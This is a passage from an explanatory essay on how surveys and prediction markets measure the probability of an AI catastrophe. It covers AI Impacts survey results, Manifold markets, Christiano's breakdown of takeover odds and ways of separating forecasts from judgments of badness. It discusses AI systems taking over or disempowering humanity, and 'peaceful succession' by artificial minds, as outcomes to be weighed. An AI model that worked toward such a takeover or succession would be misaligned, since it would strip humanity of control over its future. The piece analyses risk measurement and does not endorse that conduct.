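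All three could therefore agree that the treaty deserves careful study, but they could not agree on whether to sign it. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* warned that China, Russia and the United States might agree to avoid ending the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

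## Questions that ask forecasters for a verdict of good or bad

Survey researchers can ask Clara and Daniel how likely a "bad" future is and let each of them decide what "bad" means, without choosing between Clara's values and Daniel's. Some of the most widely quoted probabilities of an AI disaster come from questions of this kind.

### Extremely good to extremely bad

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues responded, about 15 percent of those invited. One question asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. The 2,704 who replied divided 100 percent among five answers, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results.

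| Long-run impact on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than now | 10% | 23% |
| good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Daniel could put comfortable dependence in the bottom row and Clara could put it near the top without either misreading the question. The question also covers a lasting dictatorship. But it still contains some moral premises. It asks about the impact on humanity, so a respondent who took it literally would leave out the suffering artificial minds. The example in the bottom row also implies that extinction is extremely bad, which Benatar would deny.

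An earlier survey, run in 2012 and 2013, used similar categories. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), experts gave a 31 percent probability that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The means for the two lowest rows in 2023 add up to 27 percent. We can't tell from the answers whether experts expected much the same future in both surveys or changed both their expectations and their standards.

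### A narrower event with a higher probability

Each participant in 2023 also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed in the cause or period they specified (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Cause and period | Responses | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
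| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of advanced AI and dying out as a result is only one way AI advances could cause human extinction. Yet the second row's median was twice as high, and with samples this large, the gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

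If everyone thinks that extinction and comparable disempowerment are extremely bad, an "extremely bad" outcome should be at least as probable as those two. But its mean probability was only 9 percent, and 38 percent of participants gave it at least a 10 percent chance. Some respondents may think that extinction or disempowerment needn't be so bad, or they may have given a lower number because they had to spread 100 percent over five answers. Grace and colleagues point to the similar medians and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people had in mind were extinction or disempowerment, but the means fit that reading less well.

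The three questions also require a verdict, though their wording is more factual. To decide whether comfortable dependence is "similarly severe", a respondent has to compare it with extinction, and Clara and Daniel make that comparison differently.

The way a factual question is asked can also change people's answers, even when their values stay the same. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they answered with a 1-in-X chance and saw the odds of some other events first, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

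### Later surveys

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results of a fourth survey, run in 2024, as still to come. Others have reused the questions with different groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of the people who volunteered to forecast AI progress in 2025 gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. It describes these volunteers roughly as junior AI professionals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the first extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. The comparison is little evidence of whether opinion has shifted since 2023, because the audience had chosen to attend and the word "unimpeded" had been added to the question.

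*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That answer combines even more judgements, because it also depends on what would be lost in a slowdown and whether a slowdown would work.

### A fifth of the best possible future

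Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, tried to define a good outcome precisely. His market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Traders choose among explanations of why things went well. In one copy of the market, the leading explanation, at 17 percent, was that some fairly simple method of training an AI to be kind works.

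An outcome is okay if it achieves "at least 20% of the maximum attainable cosmopolitan value" and existing humans don't die or suffer another awful fate. "Cosmopolitan" value doesn't favour one's own species, so strange minds with good lives count too. The "maximum attainable" is what a successful transition to superintelligence could have achieved. Yudkowsky specifies the ideal using his own proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Under this proposal, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those wants agree.

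Unlike respondents to the AI Impacts question, traders are supposed to apply Yudkowsky's standard instead of their own. Someone who puts humanity first may reject that standard. Taken literally, the clause about death also prevents a peaceful succession by artificial minds from counting as okay, however happy they are, because everyone alive today would die of old age. But one listed answer, in which civilisation collapses and a wiser one replaces it, counts as okay even if many current humans die.

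The 20 percent line is hard to defend as well. In the forum thread *Manifold: If okay AGI, why?*, a commenter asked why 20 percent of the maximum is okay when 0.00002 percent is not. If value were proportional to the number of stars people could use, and the maximum were all of the about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, 0.00002 percent would be 40,000 stars. Most people would be delighted with that, but someone who thinks every unused star is a loss of possible happy lives would consider it a nearly total failure.

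To resolve the market, a judge would have to know the best possible future, what humanity would have wanted under ideal conditions, and what fraction of that it got. Perhaps a superintelligence that had carried out the extrapolation could work this out, but people would need some other reason to trust its answer. Manifold says it will itself decide the result of a sister market with the same definition. In another market, traders bet on why Yudkowsky's will end in "N/A", or no result. Until Yudkowsky's market resolves, traders can profit only by predicting how prices will move, so the prices partly reflect traders' guesses about one another.

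Some markets avoid the problem by having traders forecast opinion. On Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders gave a 69 percent chance that the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in the next AI Impacts survey would exceed 5 percent, its level in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Anyone can check that when the results come out. But it is a forecast of what researchers will say, much like the expected vote shares in the LEAP survey, so its accuracy doesn't depend on what AI eventually does.

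### One set of beliefs, four headline numbers

People in the AI industry often state a "p(doom)", their own estimate of the probability of disaster from AI. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A week later, Shendruk (2026) defined p(doom) in *Stop trusting the extinction math* as the probability of extinction alone.

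The best-known probability estimates are for different outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and in 2023 Yoshua Bengio gave a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both in a passage about avoiding extinction, although neither man's wording is limited to extinction.

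The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano showed in 2023 how much the choice of outcome matters when he broke his views into parts. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out those parts.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over, including systems that other AI builds later | 22% |
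| humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years | 46% |

The 20 percent consists of 11 points for deaths caused by a takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46 percent consists of the 22 points for takeover, the same 9 points for other mass deaths, and 15 for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. All four figures reflect the same beliefs, and a journalist could report any of them as Christiano's p(doom).

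The largest figure also depends on a verdict about which outcomes are bad. Christiano expects most people to survive at least the first ten years in about half of takeovers. If Clara accepted all his forecasts but thought that people would live well in those cases, she would subtract about 11 points from his figure and get 35 percent. She might also disagree with him about which commitments are unwise.

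Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Christiano said in an online discussion that his 15 percent estimate would rise to about 50 if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover. He also warned that his answers vary from day to day, so the difference between 20 and 22 percent means nothing. His estimates of 22 and 46 percent differ mostly because they are for different questions.

### What "all humans" covers

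In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. Like the strict biological definition of extinction, his wording excludes every outcome with human survivors. It also excludes peaceful succession, in which nobody is killed. The estimate is almost purely a forecast, because someone who would welcome human extinction could agree with it.

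Even so, its meaning changed as others repeated it. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the sentence that Shendruk quotes. Shendruk paraphrased "within the next decade" as "by 2030". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. The headline refers to extinction, but people could lose control irreversibly without dying out.

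Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) objects that giving a figure like Hubinger's implies expertise that nobody has, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 percent, likewise calls such numbers gut feelings. This objection is a good reason not to treat the numbers as measurements, but it applies as much to Hubinger's precise event as to a vague "doom", so it doesn't favour either type of question.

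### Asking for the forecast and the verdict separately

Verdict questions cause the most trouble when researchers combine the answers. Suppose Clara and Daniel both expect a 10 percent chance of extinction, a 30 percent chance of comfortable dependence and a 60 percent chance of self-government. Asked for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, Clara says 10 percent because she counts only extinction, and Daniel says 40 because he also counts dependence. The average, 25 percent, isn't the probability that either of them gives to any of these futures, and Daniel looks four times as pessimistic about AI although their forecasts are the same. Different forecasts can also produce the same answer. Farid expects a 40 percent chance of extinction and no chance of dependence, so he gives the same answer as Daniel but would want very different precautions.

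One remedy is to ask forecasters separately how likely each of several described outcomes is and how bad it would be. Researchers could then average the forecasts and report the range of judgments about badness alongside them, and readers could apply their own judgments. Carlsmith did something similar by making his verdict on disempowerment a separate premise.

Verdicts are comparable only if everyone uses the same scale. One way to set it is to ask each person the highest risk of extinction they would accept to escape an outcome, if the gamble would otherwise lead to self-government. On the values given earlier, Clara would accept at most a 5 percent risk to escape dependence, and Daniel would accept up to 80 percent. The method fails for anyone who prefers extinction to self-government, and some people will refuse to gamble with humanity at all.

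Existing surveys support asking separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. In 2023, 73 percent of the 1,345 AI researchers who answered said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern, but Grace and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether respondents thought this especially likely or especially disastrous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full report on the survey of 272 experts, is more informative because the experts rated likelihood and severity separately, then chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24 for severity but eighth for concern, a mismatch that a single question about concern would have hidden. The report suggests that some risks may have been more salient, or that the severity scale missed something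 the experts cared about.

However, verdicts can never be fully separated from forecasts, because rating a broad outcome involves predicting what form it will take. If Daniel rates an AI takeover 60 on a scale where extinction is 100, he may think that every takeover would be moderately bad, or he may expect half of them to be as bad as extinction and the other half to rate only 20. Researchers can split "takeover" into finer descriptions, but longer lists distort probability estimates. Yudkowsky warns traders in his market that spelling out 15 ways for things to go well makes a good outcome seem more likely than it is. Making the probabilities add up to 100 percent limits this distortion but doesn't remove it, since people may still assign too much probability to whichever outcome has the most entries.

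A list will also miss outcomes that nobody thought to describe. Researchers could add a final entry for "anything else you would consider as bad as extinction", which would still ask for a verdict, but only on outcomes not already listed. If respondents gave this entry 1 percent, the descriptions would have captured most of what they fear, but if they gave it 20 percent, the researchers would need to ask what they had in mind.
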